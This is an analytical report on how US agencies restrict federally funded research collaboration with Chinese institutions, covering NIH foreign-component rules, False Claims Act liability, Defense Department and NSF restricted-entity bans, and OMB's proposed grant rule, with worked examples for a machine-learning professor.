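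The Act also forbids agencies from carrying out its rules in ways that target or stigmatize people because of their race, ethnicity or national origin. GAO could test this only at the NIH, the one agency of the five with usable data on race. Asian researchers faced most of the allegations there, but the share of cases that ended in a serious violation did not differ significantly between racial groups. This is some evidence against bias in how the agency decides cases, but much weaker evidence against bias in who comes under suspicion.

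### Foreign co-authors at the NIH and NASA

At the NIH, a foreign co-author can create a duty beyond those in the Common Forms. The agency calls a significant part of a project that takes place outside the United States a "foreign component". Applicants have to justify any foreign component in the proposal, and researchers who want to add one after the award need the agency's approval first, even if no grant money goes abroad. The rule applies to every country, not only China.

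In May 2026, *Science*'s *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* (2026) reported that parts of the NIH were privately telling grantees to seek permission for any paper with an author at a foreign institution, even when all the work had taken place in the United States. Rock-Torcivia (2026), citing the *Science* report in *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*, writes that some grantees said the agency had asked them to remove published papers with foreign co-authors from their progress reports. One institute reportedly required research centers to promise that their authors would not work with the same foreign co-authors again.

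NIH responded within days that it had not changed its definition. But its *Reminder* (2026), published on May 27, also states that "most instances of co-authorship represent a foreign component". The existing definition only lists collaborations likely to lead to co-authorship among the activities that *may* be significant. Although the wording of the rule is the same, a grantee with a foreign co-author should now expect to need approval.

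Two weeks later the agency went through examples with university administrators in NIH's *Foreign Component Case Studies* (2026):

- A student does all the research in the United States, then takes a job abroad before the paper comes out. This is not a foreign component.
- A postdoc moves to Canada and helps to edit the manuscript from there. This is not one either.
- A researcher abroad joins regular video calls, gives substantive advice on methods and becomes a co-author, without any payment. This is a foreign component.
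- A foreign co-author works only on a part of the study that nonfederal money paid for. This is not.

These answers are narrower than the demands *Science* described, because they depend on where the funded work took place. The video-call example still fairly describes how many machine-learning groups work together. A professor with an NIH grant for software that reads medical scans would need approval before developing it with a colleague in Shanghai. The agency insists that it does not discourage such work, but having to wait for permission makes a project less attractive.

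Universities have become more cautious. Since July, the University of California, San Francisco has required lead researchers to attest that they understand the rules on foreign collaboration, and it tells them to report any new foreign co-author immediately (UCSF, *NIH Enforcement*, 2026). In August, the University of Colorado's medical campus told staff that the NIH was reportedly flagging more progress reports with foreign co-authors (CU Anschutz, *Reminder*, 2026).

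The Wolf Amendment gives NASA the strictest rule on China, and prosecutors used that rule against Anming Hu. In 2026 the agency reportedly warned some grantees that papers with co-authors in China might have broken the rule. NASA denies adopting a new interpretation, but Rock-Torcivia reports that Northwestern University now advises its NASA-funded researchers that nobody with connections to a Chinese institution may take part in their projects, regardless of nationality.

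### Liability for false or missing information

The Common Forms list the laws a researcher may break by omitting information. These include the false statements law used in the China Initiative cases and the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of a false claim.

The False Claims Act is a civil law, so it carries no prison sentence, but it is easier for the government to use than criminal laws. The government must show that a researcher knew the information was false, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly disregarded the truth, but not that the researcher specifically meant to defraud anyone. The standard of proof is also lower than in a criminal trial. An honest mistake is still not a violation, and the false information must be material.

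A violator can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a court treated an entire $500,000 grant as lost, the damages would be $1.5 million. Universities can be liable too, since they receive the money and make their own certifications. Private citizens who know of a violation can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, so a disgruntled colleague could start a case.

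Clear forms let a professor find out in advance that an unpaid post abroad must be disclosed, which was harder when each agency had its own instructions. But a professor who has signed a statement that the list is complete will have trouble explaining why a post in Beijing is missing. Although Hu was cleared because he lacked intent, that might not be a sufficient defense in a civil case today.

Joint papers can also expose grantees to this threat. Kristin West of COGR told *Science* that NASA had warned some grantees of possible lawsuits under the False Claims Act over work with China. The government could treat their grants as improperly spent because of who co-wrote a paper, even if their forms were accurate.

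### One professor's forms

Suppose a machine-learning professor in Ohio applies to NSF for $600,000 to study how language models can write their own training problems. The professor holds an unpaid adjunct post at a university in Beijing, which pays for one visit a year. A colleague there helps write some of the group's papers. A Chinese cloud company has given the group $60,000 in computing credit. Neither the university nor the company is on any list, so the bans that depend on listing don't apply.

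A professor with an adjunct post at a Beijing university must list it on the biographical sketch. If the university also provides students or research money, the professor reports those as other support. NSF can ask to see the contract, so the professor has to keep a copy.

The post may be unpaid, but the free trip and perhaps the title count as compensation, and the sponsor is in China. Whether a federal grantee can legally hold the post therefore depends on the contract. If it requires only two lectures a year and either side can end it, the professor can sign the certification. If it requires the professor to recruit doctoral students into the program or to win Chinese government grants through the Beijing university, NSF can't fund the proposal while the professor is under that contract and among the proposal's senior/key personnel.

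Leaving the post off the form could expose the professor to liability under the False Claims Act. It might also turn a permissible appointment into a malign one, because one of the nine tests covers posts that violate the terms of a federal award.

The professor does not have to list the co-author on either Common Form just for helping to write papers. NSF has long collected a separate list of applicants' recent co-authors, mainly to avoid choosing them as reviewers. If the two researchers have a separate joint project, the professor must report it as other support, including any unpaid time. With an NIH grant, the professor would probably need approval before the colleague contributed from Beijing. With a NASA grant, the work might not be allowed.

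If the company's gift is credit for the NSF project itself, the professor lists it in the proposal's description of facilities and equipment. If the credit is for other research, the professor lists it under other support if he or she has promised time in return, perhaps to test the company's software. Without such a promise, the professor need not report it, but the university must still include the gift in its annual report to NSF because it is worth more than $50,000. If the company expects unpublished code from the federal project in exchange and the professor has no authority to share it, the arrangement is malign.

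Once the paperwork is in order, the talent-program ban and the disclosure rules do not stop the professor and the colleague from working together every day. They can also share unpublished work if the export rules do not apply. The forms require a short statement of each project's objectives, and this requirement is the same for a model that writes its own training problems as for any other research topic. If a US company pays for the project and the professor has no federal grants or applications, the professor does not have to fill in the forms.

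## Defense Department and NSF bans on working with listed institutions

The Defense Department no longer pays for research with institutions on certain US government lists, and on July 8, 2026, NSF announced that it would stop doing so too. A professor may therefore have to give up a Chinese partner even after disclosing the partnership honestly. According to *General Research Security Requirements*, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's guide for its researchers, NSF's ban depends on whether an institution is on a list, not simply on which country it is in, so an American group may lose a partner at one Chinese university but keep one at another nearby.

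### From reducing risk to prohibiting partners

Until recently both agencies decided case by case. In June 2023 the Defense Department adopted a policy of reviewing fundamental research for security risks and published its Section 1286 list. AAU wrote in 2024 that the policy had helped the department and universities find ways to reduce risks. NSF's TRUST review took the same approach. A professor who wanted to study image recognition with a colleague at a listed university might have saved the project by agreeing to limits on travel or on what the colleague could see.

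Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes NSF's new policy as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. NSF gave its reasons in an open letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. The agency argues that reducing the risk of working with the restricted organizations is not sufficient, because the government has already decided that their behavior warrants restrictions.

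That conclusion does not quite follow, because the government listed these organizations for reasons ranging from missile research to forced labor, and safeguards that are useless against one danger may be adequate against another. A better argument for a ban is that it is clear. A university can check a partner's name against a list in minutes, before anyone writes a proposal. TRUST offered no such certainty because its criteria were unspecified. But a ban also treats all projects with a listed university alike, whether they concern hypersonic missiles or Mandarin grammar.

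### What the defense acts bar

Congress passed the first of these bans in December 2024, as section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. According to AAU's *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024), the Defense Department may not use its funds to award a university a grant or contract "for the specific purposes of conducting fundamental research" with an institution on the Section 1286 list.

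AAU has summarized the ban in two other ways. Its running list of security measures describes a ban on funding universities that conduct fundamental research with listed institutions. Its *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes a restriction on funding if an individual receives support from a listed institution.

Suppose one professor at a university works with a listed Chinese institution, and another, who has no ties to China, applies for a defense grant in robotics. If the ban covers only grants for joint work, the robotics professor is still eligible. If it covers universities that do any joint work, the robotics professor is ineligible because of a colleague's collaboration. If it depends on applicants' personal support, the university would have to find out who pays each applicant.

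The ban probably covers only awards made for the "specific purpose" of joint research, which is the narrowest version. Legilist's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary of the whole act, also describes it this way. LegisLetter's *S. 1071* (2025), which itemizes the laws that the 2026 act amended, shows that Congress extended the ban without changing its scope, adding only the words "or fiscal year 2026".

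Congress also considered broader versions but did not adopt them. One House proposal would have cut off defense funding to universities that had agreements with institutions of concern in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless they obtained a waiver. Another would have required universities to certify every year that the lead researcher on a defense project was not doing fundamental research with an institution of concern, and to check this against public information. A third would have required lead researchers in critical technologies to promise not to take paid work from such institutions for ten years after leaving a project. According to AAU, the final act used the Senate's narrower text, with a clarifying amendment.

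None of these summaries mentions co-authorship. If a proposal names a listed university as a partner, the award would be for joint research and the ban would apply. If a professor wins a grant to study robot grasping and a colleague at a listed university later helps with one of the papers, section 238 does not clearly cover that paper on the narrow reading, because the grant was not awarded for joint research. The Senate's original text also covered anyone employed by a listed institution, which would have made it harder to treat the colleague as a private individual, but AAU's summary of the final version does not include this provision.

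The assistant secretary of defense for science and technology can waive the ban for a particular award if the work is in the US national security interest. The department must notify the armed services committees of both houses within 30 days of the award. It must also report to Congress each year on the waivers, including the reasons for granting them, the partners, the technology involved, the length of the work and who will own the resulting intellectual property. An official who grants a waiver therefore has to be willing to defend that specific project to Congress. That may be feasible for research on tracking epidemics, but few officials would want to do it for a project on self-improving AI.

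Section 238 covers money for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 only, so Congress must renew it for the ban to apply to later budgets. According to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill for fiscal year 2027 reached the Senate calendar on June 15, 2026, and the House has had its own version since May. Without an extension, the ban could still cover some awards made in fiscal year 2027, because the department can usually award research money for a year after the one for which Congress provided it.

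### The Defense Department's own, wider ban

The Defense Department has since gone well beyond section 238. It judges fundamental research projects by rules in a document called the decision matrix. The 2026 matrix prohibits using defense funds for fundamental research in collaboration with organizations on 13 lists, according to *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* (Washburn, 2026), a notice to researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. The three main lists are the Section 1286 list, the Section 1260H list and the Commerce Department's Entity List.

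The matrix differs from the act in three ways that affect joint papers. It adds companies, which the Section 1286 list largely leaves out. It covers equipment from listed organizations as well as work with them. According to Washburn, its test is whether defense money pays for research that a listed organization takes part in, whatever the grant's original purpose. The colleague who joined the robot-grasping project halfway through would be a problem under the matrix even if section 238 did not apply.

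Washburn tells researchers with defense funding to immediately stop collaborating with listed organizations on their defense-funded projects, to start no new collaborations, and to stop using those organizations' equipment. In the same notice, it tells them to stop using Claude and other AI platforms from Anthropic, an American company. The Defense Department has prohibited these platforms in connection with its funding. An AI researcher with a defense grant therefore has to check what software the group uses as well as who its co-authors are.

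How the equipment rule applies to downloaded models is less clear. A server from a listed Chinese company is obviously equipment, but a language model that a listed company has published for anyone to use is harder to classify, since the researcher gets no machine and has no contact with its developers. Washburn advises researchers with other federal funding to look for alternatives to listed organizations' software as well as their hardware, but this advice concerns possible future restrictions, not what the defense rule says.

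The department also discourages some work it does not fund. Kharon, a sanctions and security risk research company, reports that the department has warned researchers about collaborating with anyone affiliated with an institution on the Section 1286 list. Such a collaboration "constitutes a compliance risk" and may hurt their chances of federal funding. A professor who writes a paper with a colleague at a listed university may therefore reasonably worry about the next federal funding application, even if the paper was privately funded.

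Section 226 of the 2025 act requires the parts of the department that award research grants to check those grants periodically for compliance with its security policy. In August 2026 the department sent audit letters to 30 universities. Audits matter because a proposal shows only the partners a researcher planned to work with at the start, and the resulting papers show who actually took part.

### Which Chinese institutions are on the lists

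The Section 1286 and Section 1260H lists are named after sections of the defense acts for fiscal years 2019 and 2021. The Section 1286 list at first covered mainly institutions with close ties to China's defense industry, along with a few in Russia and Iran. It included the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities that specialize in military technology. Later updates added dozens of military academies and defense laboratories, and in 2025 the department began to add civilian universities.

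On July 23, 2026, it added Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University, bringing the list to 130 institutions. This was a large change for AI, since Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are among China's leading research universities. Nine days earlier, *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), an article from 丁香园, a Chinese website for medical professionals, had named both among the prominent universities not found on the lists under their own names.

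| Institution | Status after the July 2026 update |
|---|---|
| Beihang University, Northwestern Polytechnical University | On the Entity List since 2001 |
| Sichuan University, Sun Yat-sen University | On at least one of the US lists |
| Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shandong University | On the Section 1286 list since July 2026 |
| Baidu, BYD | On the Section 1260H list |
| Tsinghua University, Peking University, Zhejiang University | Not found under their own names in mid-July, and not among the three civilian universities added later that month |

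Tsinghua and Peking University, two of the largest contributors to NeurIPS, are absent, which leaves a large gap in any attempt to restrict AI research using lists. However, a laboratory or company connected to an unlisted university may have its own entry. For example, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company, went on the Entity List in September 2025, ten months before the university with which it had signed a cooperation agreement appeared on the Section 1286 list.

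Kharon's evidence against the newly listed universities is about weapons and chips. It reports that a national laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's materials science school helped research hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles. At least five of the university's schools hold licenses recognizing their contributions to military-quality products. Fudan's microelectronics school lists military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users, among its guiding goals. The chip company's customers include the Chinese military.

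This is a serious reason to avoid joint work with that materials laboratory. It is a much weaker reason to avoid working with a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong who studies how language models learn to check their own answers. Supporters of listing the whole university could reply that its schools share staff and computers, and that outsiders cannot tell how a result will be used next. But that argument would justify banning almost any university with a defense laboratory, including many American ones if China adopted the same rule.

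The lists will probably continue to grow. Nazak Nikakhtar, a lawyer and former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that governments tend to use a new power of this kind first on targets that are easy to justify, and then broaden it. The 2026 defense act also calls for an updated list of Chinese universities that conduct military research or host military laboratories, which would provide candidates for new listings. Another provision links the Section 1260H list to other restricted-entity lists, so one listing could lead to another, though AAU describes companies moving from the 1260H list to the others and the provision's title suggests the reverse.

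Adding an institution to a list extends the bans to it without changing their wording. A defense-funded group that began a project with Shanghai Jiao Tong in June 2026, for example, had a partner that was not yet on the Section 1286 list but was by August.

### The evidence for the bans and the case against them

Supporters of the bans rely heavily on published papers as evidence. Papers usually list their funding and their authors' institutions, so an investigator can search for those that acknowledge a federal grant and have an author at a listed institution. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes letters that used this method on a professor with a position at a Chinese center for high-pressure science. The center belongs to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, and both are on the Entity List. About 58 of the professor's co-authored papers acknowledged Energy Department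 support, and 31 of these were with the center.

These numbers are good evidence of a close and lasting relationship with a weapons institution, but weaker evidence of harm. A joint paper usually acknowledges every author's funders together, so the federal money may have paid only for the American side of the work. The results were also public, and an Entity List entry did not by itself forbid fundamental research. The number of papers therefore does not measure the number of violations. It also does not measure how much unpublished know-how the partners exchanged, which is the strongest reason to worry about the relationship.

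Critics have also complained to NSF that universities it put in charge of designing research security systems, including Texas A&M, were themselves working with Chinese defense institutions. If so, this may reflect carelessness by the universities, how common such partnerships were before the bans, or both.

Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which has pressed for tighter limits. He called NSF's ban commendable and common sense, and urged other agencies to follow it, according to *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 观察者网 about a report in *Science*. It also quotes Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist, who thought the policy would only harm American science. Michelson had earlier organized hundreds of Stanford faculty members against legislation that Moolenaar supported.

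Denis Simon, a former executive vice chancellor of Duke Kunshan University, a joint American and Chinese university near Shanghai, feared that the policy would let Moolenaar get anyone he liked added to the lists. A member of Congress cannot list an institution directly but can press the departments that do. Two leading civilian universities were added two weeks after NSF's letter, which makes Simon's general concern about expansion look reasonable, whoever was behind the additions.

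Chinese officials and state media have also attacked the bans. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of politicizing scientific cooperation and using it as a weapon. *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, argues that NSF is stretching the Entity List and the Section 1260H list far beyond their purpose, since neither prohibits joint research.

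That accurately describes what those lists originally did, but a funder can refuse to pay for legal work. The argument therefore shows only that NSF has chosen a new use for the lists, not that it lacks the power to do so. 胡 also leaves out the Section 1286 list, which has always been about research. The prediction of a chilling effect on work with unlisted partners or on projects that NSF does not fund is better supported, because American scientists reacted in just that way to the China Initiative.

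The strength of the case for a ban depends a good deal on the partner. The Energy Department has a clear reason not to help pay for research with a nuclear weapons academy. A ban on working with a civilian university also stops a great deal of research with no known connection to the reason for the listing, and supporters have produced less evidence that the benefits justify this loss.

### What NSF's policy would require

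By 胡's estimate, NSF provides about a quarter of federal funding for basic research at US universities, so its ban could affect far more academic AI research than the Defense Department's. NSF said in its July letter that the new policy will bring it into line with the department and reduce the burden of complying with different rules.

The lists are in an appendix to the letter. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12, compared with the Defense Department's 13. UCSF groups them under the departments of War, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, the Federal Communications Commission, and Customs and Border Protection. They include the Section 1286 and Section 1260H lists. 丁香园 considers the Entity List and the Section 1286 list the most important for universities.

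The policy has two main parts. The first is about NSF's money, which organizations may not receive if the purpose is to conduct research in collaboration with a listed organization or its employees. This resembles section 238. The second is about people, and goes further. Senior/key personnel may not:

- collaborate with a listed organization, or anyone it employs, on research funded by their NSF award
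- hold an appointment or position with a listed organization while the award lasts
- receive research support from a listed organization while the award lasts

The first of these personal duties covers only NSF-funded work. A professor may not bring a Fudan colleague into that work, even if the proposal never mentioned Fudan and the colleague asks for nothing in return. The other two apply regardless of the project. For example, an honorary chair at Shanghai Jiao Tong would disqualify a professor from serving as senior/key personnel, even if the professor never discussed the NSF project there.

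Coverage also depends on who counts as an employee. A scientist on Fudan's payroll remains its employee while visiting Ohio for a year, so NSF-funded work with that visitor would be prohibited even if all the work took place in Ohio. A scientist with one post at Fudan and another at an unlisted company is also a Fudan employee. A Chinese citizen who works at the American university is not covered, because the rule depends on employer, not nationality. The status of doctoral students at a listed university is less clear, since many are not employees. An American professor might argue that a paper with such a student is permissible, but the student's supervisor would normally be an employee of the listed university, and the computers would normally be its property.

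Both the researchers and their university would have to certify compliance when they submit a proposal. The university's authorized organizational representative would sign for the university. The university would also have to make sure its researchers knew about the ban, and to find and deal with any prohibited activity before spending NSF's money.

The law firm Steptoe warns that a false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act. It advises universities to have a central office review NSF applications instead of letting professors prepare them on their own. Universities have good reason to follow this advice, since few administrators will risk their NSF funding for one joint paper. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* lists NSF as the university's second-largest federal funder, worth $37.3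 million in fiscal year 2026.

### Whether the policy is in force

NSF's letter announced a policy that the agency intended to apply in fiscal year 2027, when its new general rules for grants took effect. These rules, the Guidance on Financial Assistance, are to replace the manual applicants now use. NSF gave the public 60 days to comment on a draft.

Chinese and American accounts in July gave October 1, 2026, the first day of the fiscal year, as the planned starting date, but the letter does not commit NSF to that date. Washburn reported that by early September NSF had begun building the restrictions into some of its reviews of proposals and awards but had not fully implemented them. NSF does not appear to have announced since then that the complete policy is in force, or to have published a final version that answers the questions below. An applicant in December 2026 can therefore expect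 NSF to ask about listed partners, but would have to check the conditions of the particular program or award to know what is binding.

It is also unclear how the ban will affect existing grants. Steptoe notes that agencies often apply new requirements only to new proposals and to some continuations of earlier awards. Under that approach, researchers in the middle of a project with Fudan could finish it and comply next time. NSF could instead ask grantees to confirm regularly that they are complying, or require confirmation each time a university draws money from a grant. Those researchers might then have to drop a co-author from work that was permitted when it began.

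### Whether a joint paper counts as collaboration

NSF's letter bans collaboration without defining it. Steptoe advises universities to consider joint publications, visiting scholars, data sharing and projects involving several institutions, any of which might count. The firm adds that because the letter refers to contracts, the ban could also cover buying standard research tools or services from a listed company, although this is uncertain.

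According to 观察者网, research advocates wanted NSF to clarify whether collaboration includes an open scientific conversation at a conference, or two researchers being named on the same paper when they worked independently. Kevin Wozniak of COGR said that co-authorship is not necessarily collaboration, though the NIH treats it as one factor in deciding whether a project counts as collaboration.

In most joint machine-learning papers, the authors have plainly worked together. They plan experiments, share code and argue about results, and it would take an odd definition to exclude this. The difficult cases are at the edges:

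- A doctoral student does all the experiments in Ohio and takes a job at Fudan before the paper is finished. The student is now an employee of a listed university, but did the research before becoming one.
- A paper reports results from 20 models, and a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong ran one of them with its own money.
- Someone at a listed university corrects an error in an American group's public code, and the group thanks them by adding their name to the paper.

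The student's new job would make no difference under the NIH's rule on foreign components, which depends on where the funded work takes place. NSF's rule depends on who employs the partner, so NSF could decide differently. Until it decides, a cautious university is likely to treat every co-author at a listed institution as a collaborator, because checking names on a paper is far easier than establishing who did what.

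Defining collaboration broadly enough to include any co-authorship would make the ban easier to enforce, because co-authorship is public, but also more arbitrary. Publishing with someone who contributed one figure would be a violation. Researchers who exchange advice every week but never publish together would be almost impossible to detect, though their conversations could pass on the know-how the ban is meant to protect just as well.

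The letter's ban on collaboration applies to NSF-funded research, not to everything a grantee does. The lists contain hundreds of Chinese names, but several of China's most important AI universities are not on them under their own names. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which carries the opening of the *Science* report, is therefore too sweeping when it says NSF decided to ban collaboration between every scientist it funds and nearly all Chinese research institutions. An NSF-funded chemist could still work with Omar Yaghi, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 and whom Tsinghua has since recruited from Berkeley. A White House proposal to bar partners in whole countries would end such collaborations.

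### A researcher with both NSF and private money

Many AI professors have an NSF grant for one project and company funding for another. Suppose the Ohio professor who studies how language models write their own training problems wins the NSF grant, and a US software company funds a separate project in which an agent searches for faster ways to train small models. The professor wants to do the company-funded project with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong.

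NSF's letter bars the colleague from taking part in the NSF project, but it does not prohibit the professor from collaborating with the colleague on research that NSF does not fund. By contrast, the certification that the House proposed for defense researchers in 2024 would also have covered the lead researcher's other fundamental research.

While working on the company project, the professor would still have to refuse any visiting professorship or research support from Shanghai Jiao Tong, or leave the NSF award. If NSF counted in-kind contributions as research support, as it sometimes does on its disclosure forms, a joint project in which Shanghai Jiao Tong supplied the computers and two doctoral students might be prohibited even though a US company paid for the American half.

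Keeping the two projects apart may be harder than it sounds, because one is about generating training problems and the other about training models on them. The following would all blur the line:

1. A doctoral student whose salary comes from the NSF grant writes code for the company project.
2. The agent in the company project uses unpublished training problems from the NSF project.
3. Both projects run on a computer cluster that the university bought with NSF money.
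4. The joint paper acknowledges the NSF grant, perhaps because the professor lists every grant out of habit.

Any of these could lead an auditor to conclude that the colleague in Shanghai had worked on NSF-funded research. The acknowledgment would be the easiest to find. A careful professor would use different students and computers, keep records of who paid for what, and publish the NSF project's training problems before using them with the colleague, who could then download them like anyone else.

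If the NSF grant were a defense grant, the company project's legal position would be similar, but the risk to the professor's career would be greater because the department has warned about ties to anyone at an institution on the Section 1286 list. The group would also have to keep listed companies' equipment out of the defense project. Washburn advises researchers not to buy such equipment, even with private money, for any shared laboratory where federally funded work may take place.

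If the colleague moved from Shanghai Jiao Tong to Tsinghua, NSF's ban would no longer stop the two from working together on either project, as long as Tsinghua and the colleague's laboratory stayed off the lists. The colleague would bring the same knowledge and could pass on the same secrets. If Tsinghua were added to the Section 1286 list halfway through, the NSF-funded part might have to end, but the company project could continue. The professor could also give up the NSF grant and rely on the company alone, and NSF would then have no say in who the co-authors were.

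## Proposals to bar collaboration with China across all federal grants

NSF's ban applies only to institutions on certain lists, so a grantee can still work with Tsinghua. On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, proposed a rule that would close this gap for every federal funder. Congress has blocked the rule until December 11, 2026. Several bills would also widen the existing bans, and one would restrict even AI research with China that receives no federal money. None appears to have become law.

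### What OMB proposed

The rule would rewrite the general conditions on federal grants, most of which have nothing to do with China. Under section 200.220, universities could no longer spend federal money to support a collaboration with a covered foreign country or a covered foreign entity. OMB (2026) counts a country as covered if federal law designates it as:

- a foreign adversary
- a country of particular concern
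- a country subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defense or intelligence

China qualifies because Commerce Department regulations already name it as a foreign adversary. The other two descriptions could cover many more countries. "Country of particular concern" is normally the State Department's term for severe violators of religious freedom, and it has applied the term to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan as well as China. The wording on restrictions might even cover allies. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, reports this concern from Cole Donovan of the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, who points to the semiconductor export restrictions that the Biden administration placed on 17 European Union countries. OMB did not specify in its definition how serious a restriction has to be, though it probably did not have those countries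 in mind.

An organization is a covered entity if it is owned or controlled by a covered country, acts on that country's behalf, has ties to the country's military or security services, or appears on certain federal lists. Tsinghua and Peking University are public universities, so the ownership test would probably include them even though they are not on the lists under their own names.

A private company in Hangzhou that is on no list and has no military ties is harder to classify. The ban would apply only if the state controls the company, or if agencies interpret collaboration "with a covered foreign country" to include work with anybody based there. OMB does not say whether it intends that interpretation. A Chinese citizen employed by an American university would not normally count, because the tests concern countries and organizations, not nationality.

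The ban would apply to spending on research, technical assistance and travel, and to indirect costs, the share of a university's spending on buildings, computer networks and administration that it charges to its grants. OMB states that grantees could still use nonfederal money to work with covered partners, but universities would have to keep the two separate. For example, if a foundation pays for a project with Tsinghua and adds 10 percent for overhead, but the real overhead is 50 percent, the university has to cover the difference, and an auditor may ask whether any of that money came from federal grants. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises institutions to review their foreign collaborations, even those that receive no federal money directly.

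An agency could make an exception if a statute expressly authorized the work. Otherwise the head of the agency, or a delegate, would have to find both that the project poses no risk to national security and that it is in the national interest. Taken literally, the no-risk requirement would prevent an official from approving a project with a small risk and a large benefit.

Section 200.202(e) would limit research awards to organizations formed under US, state or tribal law. An organization formed in any other country could receive one only if a statute expressly authorized it or a senior appointee found a compelling interest. This rule alone would change little for most joint papers, because the American university normally holds the grant for its side of the work.

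The same section would also create a "domestic-first framework". An agency could fund work abroad, or work by a foreign organization, only if it found the work justified, consistent with the program's aims and in the national interest. It should consider whether the science requires the foreign component, whether the partner has expertise, data or facilities that are not reasonably available in the United States, what American science would gain, and whether the foreign site is as capable as a domestic one. A telescope in Chile would pass easily, but a machine-learning group in London might not, because its code would run just as well in the United States. The applicant would have to show that the group knows something American groups do not.

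Foreign organizations could still receive part of a grant through an American university, or work for it as contractors. Section 200.220 would bar Chinese public universities from doing either unless the agency made an exception.

Other parts of the rule would make funding for all joint work less certain. According to Ropes & Gray, grants could pay for publication only if a statute required it or the agency approved the cost in advance, and for conference attendance only if the award's terms expressly allowed it. An agency could also end a grant that no longer served its priorities or the national interest, without having to offer an appeal. A group with permission to work with a foreign partner could lose its grant partway through because the administration's priorities had changed.

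### How the rule differs from the Wolf Amendment

OMB presents section 200.220 as an extension of the Wolf Amendment. The original 2011 text barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from bilateral work with China or any Chinese-owned company unless a law specifically authorized it. Later versions let the agencies do such work if they first consult the FBI and certify to Congress that it meets certain conditions.

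| | Wolf Amendment | Section 200.220 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Spending laws passed by Congress | A regulation issued by OMB |
| Money | The named agencies' spending in general | Grants and similar awards from across the government |
| Countries | China | China and all other covered countries |
| Type of work | Bilateral | Bilateral and multilateral |

The most important difference may be the treatment of multilateral work. A NASA-funded group in Ohio could argue that a project with partners in Toronto and Beijing is multilateral, so the Wolf Amendment does not forbid it. Section 200.220 would remove that argument. In its comment to OMB, Stand Up for Science warned that one researcher from China could force federally funded Americans out of a large consortium. The other members would be unlikely to leave with them, especially in physics, where a collaboration may have more than a thousand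 foreign partners. Zhang reports that the rule could cut off grants for American work at the Large Hadron Collider.

Machine-learning groups are usually much smaller and can choose their partners more freely. But an American group could still have to withdraw from a shared project for testing language models if a Chinese public university joined it.

OMB's legal reasoning is that Congress has already found such collaboration risky for some agencies, so a uniform standard would reduce the risk for the government as a whole. But Congress has had since 2011 to add NSF and the NIH to the Wolf Amendment and has not done so. When it restricted the Defense Department's research partners in 2024, it based the ban on one list. These decisions are at least as good evidence that Congress wanted different rules for different agencies as that it wanted one rule for all.

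The exceptions might not help many projects. Zhang cites an analysis that found the approval process "heavily discourages NASA leadership" from proposing joint work with China, however useful. Donovan expects universities to react the same way to OMB's rule, limiting their foreign ties and asking for permission only when they have to.

### Whether grantees would lose the fundamental research exclusion

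Stand Up for Science also argues that limits on foreign collaboration would disqualify grant-funded research from the fundamental research exclusion. If so, researchers might need export licenses to share unpublished results with foreign colleagues and students, and the Commerce and State departments would have many more applications to process.

The wording of the exclusion gives this argument some support. The Commerce Department defines fundamental research partly as work for which researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". A professor who takes a grant that forbids spending on work with Tsinghua has accepted a restriction that the government justifies on national security grounds.

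But the exclusion is mainly about freedom to publish. Section 200.220 would limit a group's spending on a partner but leave it free to publish. The group could post its paper and code online, where colleagues at Tsinghua could download them. Congress and the Defense Department also seem to assume that research can remain fundamental when a funder bans some partners, since their own bans on listed institutions apply to fundamental research. The argument is therefore probably wrong. Still, Zhang notes that some agencies have moved to limit the exclusion in recent years, so universities have reason to want a clear answer from OMB.

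The rule on publication costs could cause more trouble. If an agency refused to pay a journal's fee, the group could publish somewhere else or post the paper for free. If the agency agreed to pay only on the condition that the group remove a result, the group would no longer be free to publish, and it could lose the exclusion by accepting the condition.

Even then, researchers would need licenses only for controlled technology, and the export rules separately exempt published material. Stand Up for Science's warning about "a vast amount of government research" is more plausible for work on spacecraft or advanced chips than for a new way to train language models.

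### The rule's status in early December 2026

OMB gave the public until July 13 to comment and proposed that the rule take effect on October 1. More than 300 organizations asked OMB to extend the comment deadline to August 27. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times about a Washington Post report, said the proposal drew nearly half a million comments. The Post analyzed 50,000 of them and found that about 88 percent were negative. That percentage is a poor measure of opinion on the China provisions, because the rule also deals with diversity programs, gender and political review of grants, and because people who dislike a proposal are more likely to comment.

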